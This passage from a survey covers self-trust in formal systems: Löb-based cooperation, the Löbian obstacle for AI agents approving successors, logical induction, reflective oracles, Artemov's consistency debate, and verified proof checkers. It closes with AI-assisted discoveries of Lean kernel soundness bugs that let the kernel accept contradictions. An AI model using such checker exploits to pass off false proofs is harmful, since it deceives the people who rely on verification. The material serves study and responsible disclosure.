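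These results make self-trust seem less paradoxical than it does for agents that need proofs. But they concern an agent that leaves a later decision to its current decision rule, so they don't show how it could judge a successor with a better way of reasoning. They also require the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, which raises further problems for a theory of probability.

### Cooperation by Löb's theorem

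Löb's theorem can also create trust. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. Each searches for a proof in PA that the other cooperates, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

The two programs cooperate, though it may look as if each would wait for the other and both would defect. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates and B the statement that the second does, and let □ mean "PA proves". For simplicity, we ignore limits on the length of the search.

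1. PA proves A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, since this is how the programs work.
2. If PA proves "A and B", then it proves A and it proves B, so by line 1 both programs cooperate. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
4. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

The programs do not have to be identical. Such a program is also hard to exploit. If its opponent always defects, then PA, assuming it is sound, does not prove that the opponent cooperates, so the program defects too.

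The theorem helps here because the programs' behaviour depends on what PA proves. A proof that they will cooperate makes them cooperate, which is why line 2 holds. But the safety of an action does not depend on whether anyone has proved it. Suppose an agent ignores this difference and counts an action as acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. Then for every action, "if T proves it acceptable, it is acceptable" holds by definition. By Löb's theorem, T proves that every action is acceptable, however dangerous.

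*A simple model of the Löbstacle* examines whether agents can use the theorem to trust their successors without such a result. Each agent in an infinite sequence reasons in PA and can continue, quit or explode. It goes through the possible utility levels from highest to lowest and takes the first action that PA proves will reach the current level. The post's first result is that these agents also fail to trust themselves, so a common theory and a known search order are not always enough for trust.

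### Does the obstacle matter?

An agent might avoid the obstacle by keeping one proof system, T, forever. It would approve a successor if T proves that the successor acts only on proofs in T (line 1), and it would not need line 2. An outside observer who believes that T is sound can then infer that all later generations are safe. Similarly, the Milawa theorem prover, which Fallenstein and Kumar discuss, lets users replace its entire proof checker if they prove that the old checker could already prove everything the new one can. The easy case in their operating-system example is also the one where no update may change the proof checker, because people then have to verify the checker only once.

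This is a good solution for many purposes, but it rules out some improvements. The agents can never adopt a stronger theory or replace proofs with a better safeguard. The special rule for successors also has to anticipate what they will look like. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an AI that spreads itself over many computers, none of which has the original agent's role. They want the agent to judge such a change by its consequences, as it judges any other action, which requires line 2.

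A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's call for collaborators on tiling, would accept these restrictions. The commenter thinks the obstacle matters for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but would prefer research on systems in which the top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while everything below it can become very powerful. It might be easier to show that such a system has the properties people want.

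*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* denies that the obstacle is a genuine problem. The post suggests that the agent can believe that its theorems match the facts without making this belief an axiom. But a commenter asked how the belief would affect the agent's decisions. If it doesn't affect them, the agent still cannot approve its successor. If it does, the agent's reasoning as a whole amounts to a larger formal system, and Löb's theorem also applies when the agent extends the belief to that system.

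Other critics doubt that real AI systems will have much use for proofs. People predict their own behaviour fairly well from experience, without formal logic, and an AI could do the same. It could also test a new version before switching to it, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's post announcing the 2013 paper, argued that there are so many possible models of a self-improving AI that work on any one of them is very unlikely to be relevant. The commenter said one could equally well model it as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own evaluation of positions.

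Yudkowsky replied that research has to start somewhere. Nobody can play perfect chess by searching every line of play, but someone who could not describe that method even in theory would not understand chess well enough to build Deep Blue. He also argued that testing is unsuitable for changes that could be catastrophic, such as changes to how an AI represents its goals, because every change adds its own risk. If each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a million changes is about 63%. Risk does not accumulate this way with proofs, because if the axioms are true, a million statements proved from them are all true.

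An agent that insists on proofs can miss improvements that have no proof, and it cannot approve even a successor that works exactly as it does. The obvious remedy makes it put off its task forever. Fallenstein and Soares think similar problems will probably affect agents that do not rely on proofs, because the argument for putting off the task does not depend on formal logic. It requires only that the agent have enough confidence in its later reasoning, and Fallenstein found almost the same paradox in a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

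This is a good reason to study the problem, but it doesn't show that an AI relying on experience and tests will run into it. In the button example, such an AI could notice that it has waited a thousand times and nobody has pressed the button. The obstacle is most serious for an AI that must be nearly certain of a change before making it and that may change its own standards of proof.

Even for that kind of AI, a proof of safety is only as good as the definition of safety it uses. If the definition is wrong, every generation inherits the mistake, and the million proved statements don't protect against it. Kumar (2017) considered it premature to prove things about AI systems while it was unclear what to prove, though he thought formal methods could already help with reasoning about successors. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), argues that progress in verification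 and language models has made self-modifying programs worth revisiting. She proposes that every modification come with a proof, so that people can establish properties of the whole system even though its code may change while it runs.

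## Reasoning with probabilities about mathematics

The Löbian obstacle affects agents that act only on proofs. Mathematicians, however, are often confident of a conjecture long before anyone proves it, and they give it up if a counterexample appears. A program could similarly revise its opinions or assign probabilities to them. Gödel's theorems don't directly apply to such a program, but it still faces some of the same limits in another form.

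### Programs that change their minds

A program that may withdraw sentences it has accepted does not produce a list of the sentences it finally keeps, so the machine that Lucas dismissed can end up with a set that is both consistent and complete.

In separate papers of 1965, Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold worked out which questions these *trial-and-error* programs can settle. Such a program may change its answer any finite number of times, and only its final answer counts. A trial-and-error program can settle the halting problem. It answers "runs forever" while it simulates the computation in question, and switches to "halts" if the simulation stops. It always ends up with the right answer, but while the answer is "runs forever", there is no general way to tell whether it is final. Trial-and-error programs still can't settle some questions, such as whether a given program halts on every input.

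No trial-and-error program ends up accepting exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Suppose such a program eventually settles on an answer for every sentence. Arithmetic can describe the program, so by the diagonal lemma there is a sentence D equivalent to "the program does not finally accept D". If the program finally accepts D, then D is false, so the program has accepted a false sentence. If it doesn't, then D is true, and the program has failed to accept a true sentence.

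Robert Jeroslow studied formal systems of this kind in 1975 and called them *experimental logics*. They can prove their own consistency, but only in a weak sense. For example, a program might start with the axioms of PA and withdraw an axiom whenever it finds a contradiction. PA can prove that the axioms the program finally keeps are consistent, since the program would have found any contradiction among them. But PA can't prove that the program keeps all of PA's axioms, because that would amount to proving Con(PA).

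### A probability assignment that describes itself

By Tarski's theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can describe its own probabilities almost exactly. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls this a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

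They add to a theory such as PA a symbol P('φ') for the probability of the sentence φ, and look for an actual assignment P of probabilities to all sentences, including those that contain the new symbol. P must obey the laws of probability and give every axiom probability 1. It must also satisfy a reflection formula for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

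So if φ has a probability strictly between 0.6 and 0.7, P is certain that it does.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's post on the result, tests this on the sentence D, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%," which is equivalent to P('D') < 0.3.

- If P(D) were 0.2, P would be certain that its probability for D is below 0.3. This is equivalent to D, so P(D) would be 1.
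- If P(D) were 0.5, P would be certain that its probability for D is above 0.3, so P(D) would be 0.
- If P(D) is exactly 0.3, there is no contradiction. The formula makes P certain that the value lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, or in any other interval around 0.3, but not which side of 0.3 it is on. P gives a 30% chance to its being slightly below, which is the probability that D should have.

D is false, since its probability is 0.3 and not less. P therefore leaves a fact about itself uncertain, but only because it lacks infinitely precise information about its own value.

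The proof that a suitable P exists uses a fixed-point theorem. For any assignment P that obeys the laws of probability and gives the axioms probability 1, let F(P) be the set of all such assignments Q that are *right about P*, meaning that Q(a < P('φ') < b) = 1 whenever a < P(φ) < b. We want a P that belongs to F(P). In outline:

1. F(P) is never empty. If we interpret the new symbol as standing for P, all the required statements about P are true together, so some Q gives them all probability 1.
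2. Any weighted average of two members of F(P) is also a member.
3. If a sequence of assignments converges to P, and members of their F-sets converge to Q, then Q is in F(P). This is where the strict inequalities matter. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so do the probabilities of φ late in the sequence.
4. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem states that under these conditions some P belongs to F(P).

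For the sentence D, Q(D) must be 1 if P(D) is below 0.3 and 0 if P(D) is above 0.3. If P(D) is exactly 0.3, Q(D) can be any probability, including 0.3.

However, no program can compute P. If one could, we could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and accept either each sentence or its negation, always choosing one with a reasonable probability given those already accepted. This would give a consistent and complete system that contains PA and whose theorems a program can list, which Gödel's first theorem rules out.

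The reflection formula also fails to guarantee sensible decisions, as a commenter on the post showed. Let G be equivalent to P('G') < 0.1, so that G has probability 0.1. One action yields 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, so it seems to be worth 9 on average. Another action always yields 5. The conditions allow a P that assigns probability 1 to the agent taking the second action, and a high probability to G conditional on the agent taking the first. An agent guided by this P takes the second action, which makes the prediction correct. The formula constrains probabilities too weakly when they are conditional on an event to which P assigns probability 0.

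Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle remained open until someone found a version that a program could compute and showed how a self-modifying agent would use it.

### A market in mathematical sentences

Ordinary probability theory is too demanding for a reasoner with limited time. If A implies B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, so a reasoner who obeys these laws must be as sure of this as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating the digit.

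*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a weaker standard that a program can meet. It treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. A slow *deductive process* outputs theorems of some theory, such as PA, and the prices change from day to day.

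A *trader* is a program that produces an order for each day n in a number of steps polynomial in n. The order may depend on all prices up to and including that day's. Each day, we value the trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes all theorems published so far true. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a *logical inductor* if no trader exploits it.

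For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys a share every day. Once the deductive process publishes the sentence, every share is worth $1, so the trader's profit grows without limit, and it never risked more than it spent before then.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys 10 shares in A at 20 cents and 10 in B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. After the theorem "A or B" appears, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every remaining truth assignment. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that the market is therefore more than a way of betting on what the theory will prove. The prices of an undecidable sentence and its negation must still come to add up to $1.

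### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm has to choose prices that allow for how traders will react to them. This might be impossible if traders could react abruptly. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or more would then profit at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices, so that a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

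Suppose one trader buys 0.8 − p shares at price p, and another buys 0.4 − p, where a negative number means selling. At 60 cents, the first buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2. Their orders cancel, so they cannot make a profit between them. The algorithm does this for all traders and sentences at once:

1. It goes through a list of all polynomial-time traders and adds one more each day.
2. It gives copies of each trader budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could lose more than the budget.
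3. It combines the copies into one large trader, with weights that shrink quickly enough for the total possible loss to be finite. If any single trader exploits the market, the large trader does too.
4. It searches for prices at which the large trader's order for day n gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a simpler relative of Kakutani's, guarantees that such prices exist.

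The large trader can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1 in total. It therefore does not exploit the market, and neither does any trader on the list.

### What a logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues derive the properties of logical inductors by describing a trader that would exploit any market without them. For example, every price converges, because if the price of a sentence kept rising above 60 cents and falling below 40, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability, and are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the theory refutes.

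Many simpler algorithms assign probabilities that converge to sensible limits, but logical inductors also recognise patterns before anyone proves them. If a polynomial-time program writes out a sequence of theorems whose proofs get longer very quickly, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if its proof will not appear for another billion days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough others.

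Where there is no usable pattern, the prices reflect how often the sentences are true. If no efficient method predicts certain very late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents until someone can calculate the digit. Logical inductors are also *calibrated* in the long run. Among sentences in a sequence that get a price near 80 cents, the proportion of true ones approaches 80%, if that proportion converges. It might not converge if the sentences come in ever-larger blocks, each entirely true or entirely false. A good reasoner who can't predict the next block may then look badly calibrated for a long time.

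Self-referential sentences cause no contradiction. For each n, let D_n be equivalent to "the price of D_n on day n is below 80 cents". These prices approach 80 cents. A program computes them, unlike the probabilities in Christiano's result, so anyone can find out whether each D_n is true by running the algorithm. But the price is so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can profit by predicting whether it will be below 80 cents.

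A logical inductor also comes to expect that its later prices will be at least as good as its present ones. Its price for a sentence today approaches its expected price for that sentence on a chosen later day. Roughly, on the assumption that its later probability for φ will be above 95%, it gives φ a probability of at least 95%. This is a probabilistic counterpart of □φ → φ, the principle behind the Löbian obstacle.

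Self-referential sentences like D_n are a sensible exception. If the later price of D_n will be exactly 80 cents, then D_n is false, so a logical inductor gives it a probability near zero on that assumption. The theorem about self-trust avoids such cases by using a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one.

### What remains of the second incompleteness theorem

A logical inductor does not help PA prove Con(PA), but it can become confident that PA has no contradiction of any particular length. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "PA has no contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches 1 as n grows. The same is true of ZFC, if ZFC is consistent, even though the inductor's deductive process uses only PA.

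A program that presumed every theory consistent until it found a contradiction would do equally well on this test. But a logical inductor also learns to give inconsistent theories a low probability of being consistent. If an efficient program lists only inconsistent theories, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "the nth theory is consistent" approaches zero as n grows, even if the shortest proof of a contradiction is far too long to have been found by then.

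The price of Con(PA), the statement that PA has no contradiction of *any* length, does not approach $1. If it did, the price of ¬Con(PA) would approach zero, and a trader could buy one share of ¬Con(PA) for under 50 cents, another for under 25 cents, and so on, without ever spending more than $1. If PA is consistent, it never refutes ¬Con(PA), so there is always a truth assignment in which all these shares pay out, and the trader would exploit the market. In effect, the price always leaves some probability for a non-standard number that codes a contradiction.

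One can assume Con(PA) and use the prices conditional on it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these prices form a logical inductor for the stronger theory PA + Con(PA). But the consistency of that stronger theory then has a limiting price below $1 for the same reason.

One might want a reasoner to become certain of a general statement if it becomes certain of every instance, but no program can approximate such a reasoner, even in the limit, if the reasoner's final probabilities also obey the laws of probability. The reasoner would end up certain of exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, starting with those that a finite calculation can check and moving on to those built from them with "for all" and "there exists". A trial-and-error program could then accept every sentence whose current probability is above one half and end up with exactly the truths of arithmetic, which no trial-and-error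 program can do.

### Running time and guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. Each day, their algorithm finds prices by trying one list of them after another and checking each list against every combination of truth values for the sentences involved. A hundred sentences have about 10³⁰ combinations.

The guarantees also hold only in the long run. One could set every price on day 23 to zero and the market would still be a logical inductor, since no trader can make an unlimited profit from one bad day. No program can calculate how long to wait for good prices, either. Suppose a program could calculate, for each theorem, a day after which its price stays within any chosen distance of $1. We could then test whether PA proves a given sentence by searching for a proof while checking whether the sentence's price meets these deadlines. If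 the sentence is not a theorem, its limiting price is below $1, so the price would eventually miss a deadline. This procedure would decide whether PA proves any given sentence, which no program can do.

An agent would also need to focus its reasoning on the questions that matter for a decision, which a logical inductor cannot do. A logical inductor's trust in its later prices applies only to the same algorithm running for longer, so it doesn't show how an agent could judge a successor with a different design.

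Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether a simplified market with a limited set of traders would work well in practice. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. It uses *Dutch books*, sets of bets that guarantee a loss for anyone who accepts them at their own stated probabilities. It trains the model against bettors with limited computing power, rather than only measuring how badly the model does against such bets. This could make a model's probabilities more consistent with one another, but would not provide the long-run guarantees of a logical inductor.

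*Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests applying logical induction to the prisoner's dilemma between programs that search for proofs about each other. Such a program reaches no conclusion until its search ends, but logical induction shows how it could assign probabilities in the meantime.

### Agents that predict each other

Two agents that try to predict each other can run into the same trouble as a predictor facing a sequence built to contradict it. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ, so the first tries to show the side it predicts the second will show, while the second tries to show the opposite of what it predicts from the first.

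A player that learns by Bayesian reasoning starts with a probability for each strategy the opponent might use. The usual guarantees that it will learn to predict the opponent require these beliefs to contain a *grain of truth*, which means they don't rule out the opponent's actual strategy. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised the problem of how to ensure this. A player could consider all computable strategies, but no program can carry out the best response to such broad beliefs. If the opponent reasons in the same way, its strategy is also not computable, so it is not among those the player considers.

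*Reflective oracles*, which Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid this problem. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. A reflective oracle can be asked whether a program, which may consult the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. It answers "yes" if that probability is above p and "no" if the program outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. Otherwise it may answer at random.

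A program can query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would always output 0, and if it always answered "no", the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and in that borderline case the rules let the oracle answer at random. This removes the contradiction, as it did for the sentence about 30%. In matching pennies, the same effect leads both players to choose heads half the time, which is the best either can do against a good opponent.

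Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use reflective oracles to solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem. They construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to any reasonable beliefs about the class. In a known game that repeats forever, Bayesian players with such beliefs come close to a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. Players that don't know the game can also come close to one if they use *Thompson sampling*, in which they pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act for a while as if it were true. A 2016 version of this work covered unknown games but, according to Wyeth and colleagues, did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem.

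*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the approach to agents that are part of the universe they predict. Its predictor considers universes that may contain agents using the same predictor, and the paper proves that a suitable oracle exists.

Reflective oracles have some of the same drawbacks as logical induction. A program can approximate the strategies of Wyeth and colleagues more and more closely, but cannot compute how close it is. The players must also share one oracle, because different reflective oracles can give different answers in borderline cases. Agents designed independently would need some way to settle on the same one.

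## Can a system certify its own consistency?

The logician Sergei Artemov argues that Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove its own consistency despite the second incompleteness theorem, because the formula Con(PA) is the wrong way to express that consistency. Other logicians have disputed this since he first posted the argument in 2019. The theorem also matters in practice to people who use one proof checker to verify another.

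### One sentence or an infinite list

Con(PA) is the single sentence "for every x, C(x)", where C(x) means that x is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2024) instead identifies PA's consistency with the infinite list C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on. He thinks this is closer to what Hilbert wanted, which was a method for showing that any given proof does not lead to a contradiction.

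If PA is consistent, it proves every sentence on the list, since each is a finite check. It doesn't follow that PA can show that it proves them all. Artemov therefore asks for a *selector proof*. For a list of sentences F₀, F₁, F₂, …, this consists of:

- a *selector*, a program s that takes any number n and returns a proof of Fₙ in PA
- a *verifier*, a single ordinary proof in PA that s does this for every n.

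Both parts are finite, and mathematicians use such proofs without giving them a name. For example, complete induction is the principle that every number has a property if each number has it whenever all smaller numbers do. No single sentence of PA states this for all properties, so the principle is a list with one sentence for each formula. The textbook proof is a recipe that turns any formula into a proof of the corresponding sentence.

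Moshe Vardi asked Artemov what was wrong with the following argument as a theory's proof of its own consistency. Let PA₁ be PA + Con(PA), let PA₂ be PA₁ + Con(PA₁), and so on, and let PA_ω combine all of these theories. Any proof in PA_ω uses finitely many axioms, so it is already a proof in some PAₙ. Con(PAₙ) is an axiom of PA_ω, so PA_ω proves that this proof does not end in 0 = 1. Artemov answered that nothing was wrong. The argument is a selector proof, and it does not conflict with the second theorem because it does not yield Con(PA_ω).

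### How PA proves the list

PA has no axioms about its own consistency, so its selector instead uses limited definitions of truth, as Pudlák's short proofs of consistency up to a given length do. Given a proof D in PA with number d, the selector finds a limit on how often the formulas in D switch between "for all" and "there exists". It then defines truth for formulas within that limit and uses the definition to prove in PA that every line of D is true and that 0 = 1 is not. Therefore 0 = 1 is not a line of D, which establishes C(d).

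If d is not the number of a proof at all, a short calculation establishes C(d). PA can follow this recipe and show that it never fails, so PA proves:

For every x, s(x) is the number of a proof in PA of C(x).

PA can use this sentence to derive C(n) for any particular n. This works because, for a specific number m and sentence A, PA proves "if m is the number of a proof of A, then A". If m is such a number, PA proves A and therefore the conditional. If it isn't, PA proves that it isn't, and the conditional follows. But to derive Con(PA), PA would need to prove, for all x at once, that if PA proves C(x), then C(x) holds. That statement is equivalent to Con(PA), because if C(x) fails, x codes a proof of a contradiction, and PA then proves everything, including C(x).

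Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, describes more exactly what the second theorem rules out. As D becomes more complex, the selector needs more of PA's induction axioms, and no finite set of them is enough for every D. For any fixed finite set of its own axioms, PA can prove that everything they imply is true. If PA could show that all the selector's proofs used only one such set, it would therefore prove Con(PA). The second theorem rules out only selectors of that kind, which he calls *compact*.

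### A selector that does no work

A much simpler selector works for the same list. Given x, it checks whether x is the number of a proof of 0 = 1. If x isn't, the selector writes out the check as a proof of C(x). If x is, the selector adds a line to that proof deriving C(x), since everything follows from a contradiction. It is easy to prove in PA that this selector always returns a proof of C(x).

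The simple selector meets the formal definition but gives no reason to think that PA is consistent. If PA had a contradiction, the selector would use it to "prove" that there was none. Artemov accepts this and excludes the selector on the informal ground that a selector's output has to be a real argument that x does not end in a contradiction. Grobner uses this same selector to extend the result to every theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic. He does not regard the result as a challenge to Gödel. He concludes that a single program can produce proofs of all the sentences on a list even if there is no proof of the one sentence that covers them all.

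Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, replies that the usual view also needs informal judgment. Rosser's sentence uses a notion of proof in which a proof counts only if no proof with a smaller number proves the opposite, and many theories can prove that they are consistent in this sense. Logicians reject this as a definition of consistency because it does not mean what it should. The comparison is fair, but once we accept that Con(PA) expresses consistency, any proof of it will do. Artemov also has to decide which proofs count, since both selectors prove the same list.

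### The dispute

When Artemov announced his result on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Chow (2019), in *Forward*, objected that logicians had long known of similar facts. For any finite set of ZF's axioms, for example, ZF proves that the set has a model and so is consistent. Artemov replied, in a message that Chow quotes, that Con(PA) fails only in non-standard models, where the supposed proof of a contradiction has an infinite number as its code. Real proofs have finite codes, so in his view the second theorem is not about real proofs. Heck (2019), in *Forward*, asked what it could mean to understand Con(PA) other than in its standard interpretation, where "for every x" covers only the ordinary whole numbers.

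Heck's point is hard to answer because every sentence of PA that begins "for every x" also covers infinite elements in non-standard models, and the verifier in a selector proof is itself a proof of such a sentence. If we replace the standard consistency sentence with a list, we should do the same for other statements, with odd results. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby 2025) shows that PA has a selector proof that all Goodstein sequences end at zero. By Artemov's standard, PA would then prove Goodstein's theorem, the best-known example of a theorem it does not prove in the usual sense. Complete induction is different because no single sentence of PA expresses it, so a list is the only option.

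In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), Heck raised a more serious problem. For *any* theory with basic arithmetic, even PA with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom, a weak fragment of PA can prove that the theory proves every item on its own consistency list. As with the simple selector, either the theory is consistent and the checks succeed, or it is inconsistent and proves everything. Artemov replied that this was a misunderstanding, because he had himself considered and rejected that notion of consistency. Heck responded that Artemov's actual proof was only an informal version of the same thing.

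Gadsby takes no side, but one result in the paper shows how little the formal part of a selector proof establishes. For any theory W, PA has a selector proof of W's consistency exactly when PA proves Con(PA) → Con(W). When W is PA, the implication is "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent", and the same statement is true of any theory. When W is PA + Con(PA), there is no selector proof. If there were, PA would prove that Con(PA) implies the consistency of PA + Con(PA), so PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency.

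Artemov and his critics agree that PA does not prove Con(PA) and that PA does prove the sentence about the selector. Selector proofs add no new theorems to PA, because PA already proves each sentence on the list separately. The two sides disagree about whether proving the list this way counts as proving consistency. Gadsby's result suggests that it does not, unless the informal argument behind the selector adds something, and that argument relies on PA's axioms being true.

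### Does it help a machine verify itself?

Artemov claims that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI, and that it undercuts the argument of Lucas and Penrose. He writes that the remaining work is in engineering, alignment and formal verification.

The Löbian obstacle remains, however. An agent that has to approve its successor in advance needs the general principle that whatever PA proves safe is safe, but a selector proof supplies only one instance of that principle at a time.

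### Weak systems that do prove Con(T)

Beginning in the 1990s, the logician Dan Willard constructed consistent theories that prove their own consistency as a single sentence, in roughly the form Gödel gave it. The second theorem doesn't apply to these theories because they prove too little arithmetic.

Willard's theories take subtraction and division as their basic operations, which never produce a number larger than the ones they start with. The theories can still express "x + y = z" (roughly, as z − y = x) and "x × y = z", and they can prove individual cases, but they cannot prove that *every* pair of numbers has a product. Repeated multiplication quickly produces enormous numbers, and the usual proof of the second theorem needs such numbers as codes for formulas and proofs. A theory that cannot prove these numbers exist cannot carry out Gödel's argument about itself.

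Some of Willard's theories prove that every pair of numbers has a sum, but they prove their own consistency only for a restricted method of proof, in which one cannot first establish a lemma and then use it. To prove that ordinary proofs from its axioms never reach a contradiction, a theory must also drop the claim that every pair has a sum.

Willard's theories prove their own consistency only because each has an axiom stating that the theory, including that axiom, is consistent. Adding such an axiom to PA would produce a contradiction. Willard showed, by reasoning in a stronger system, that it doesn't in his theories. A machine that used such a theory could assert its own consistency, but it couldn't prove that 2ⁿ exists for every n, which makes the theory a poor basis for ordinary mathematics or for reasoning about programs. These theories also don't prove the full reflection principle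 that an agent needs to trust a successor.

### Proof checkers that verify proof checkers

A proof checker can be wrong because its logic is inconsistent or because its code does not follow the logic. People can verify the code with another proof checker, or even with the same one. To prove that the logic is consistent, they need a stronger system or an extra assumption.

HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic. Its *kernel*, the part that checks every proof, has about 400 lines of code. In 2006 its author, John Harrison, used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of this kernel, leaving out the rules for introducing definitions. He first proved the consistency of HOL Light's logic without the axiom that there is an infinite set. He also proved the consistency of the full logic, but for this he had to add a new axiom that provides a larger universe of sets. In both cases the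 system used for the proof is stronger than the system proved consistent.

Milawa, the prover whose users can replace its checker, has a much weaker logic than HOL. Jared Davis and Magnus Myreen could therefore prove in HOL4, without adding an axiom, that Milawa accepts only true statements. Their proof covers the machine code that runs Milawa. Candle, a version of HOL Light that appeared in 2022, has a similar guarantee. Its developers also worked in HOL4, but Candle's logic is as strong as HOL4's, so they had to assume that there is a universe of sets in which all of HOL's axioms are true. If HOL4 is consistent, it cannot prove this assumption.

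The proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq, has a more complicated logic, in which proofs are programs and checking them involves running calculations. Sozeau (2021), in *Touring the MetaCoq Project*, describes an effort to verify a realistic checker for Coq in Coq itself. According to *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025), the project, now called MetaRocq, has proved that its checker accepts exactly the right proofs and always finishes. The proof assumes *normalisation*, meaning that every calculation in the logic eventually stops. Normalisation implies that the logic is consistent, so Rocq cannot prove it for its own full logic, but it can for a smaller one. *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023) describes how Bruno Barras and Benjamin Werner proved normalisation in Coq for the Calculus of Constructions, a core part of Coq's logic, and certified a small proof assistant for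 it in 1997.

Most of the recent computer-checked proofs by AI use Lean, whose official kernel is written in C++. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second kernel written in Lean, so that people can prove things about it in Lean. It can check the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the C++ version. Carneiro had defined Lean's logic precisely and proved some basic facts about it, but had not yet proved that the new kernel follows it. An important step, that any expression has essentially only one type, was now a conjecture because he had found an error in his earlier proof.

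Carneiro had shown that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC remains consistent with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals added, though that proof covered an older version of Lean. He does not expect to prove Lean's soundness in Lean without assumptions, because of Gödel's second theorem. He cannot assume normalisation either, because some calculations in Lean never terminate. The checker stops after 1,000 nested calls, which is enough for everything in Mathlib.

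### Bugs in Lean

People now accept some results solely because they pass the Lean proof checker. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude in November 2026, is about 17 million lines of Lean. A day after he announced it, the organisation that develops Lean expressed "full confidence" in the proof, having run it through the checker.

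A few months earlier, researchers had repeatedly found ways to make Lean's kernel accept a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Patrick Hulin found the first of these bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026. Exploiting it required running a malicious program alongside the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in cruder ways.

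Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It exploited an error in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions, according to Lean's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and the developers released a fix the same day. This bug was worse because it also got past comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources. An independent kernel called nanoda did not have this bug but had a different one. Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both, according to Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026.

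In August Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more problems, found with the company's internal models. In one, the kernel stored which expressions it had found to be equal and combined these results, so the result of a check could depend on earlier checks. Another led to a false proof that nanoda also accepted, according to Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026. The third was in the software that manages Lean's memory, where a 32-bit counter could overflow. According to Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026, all three need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from an untrusted source but not for people checking their own work.

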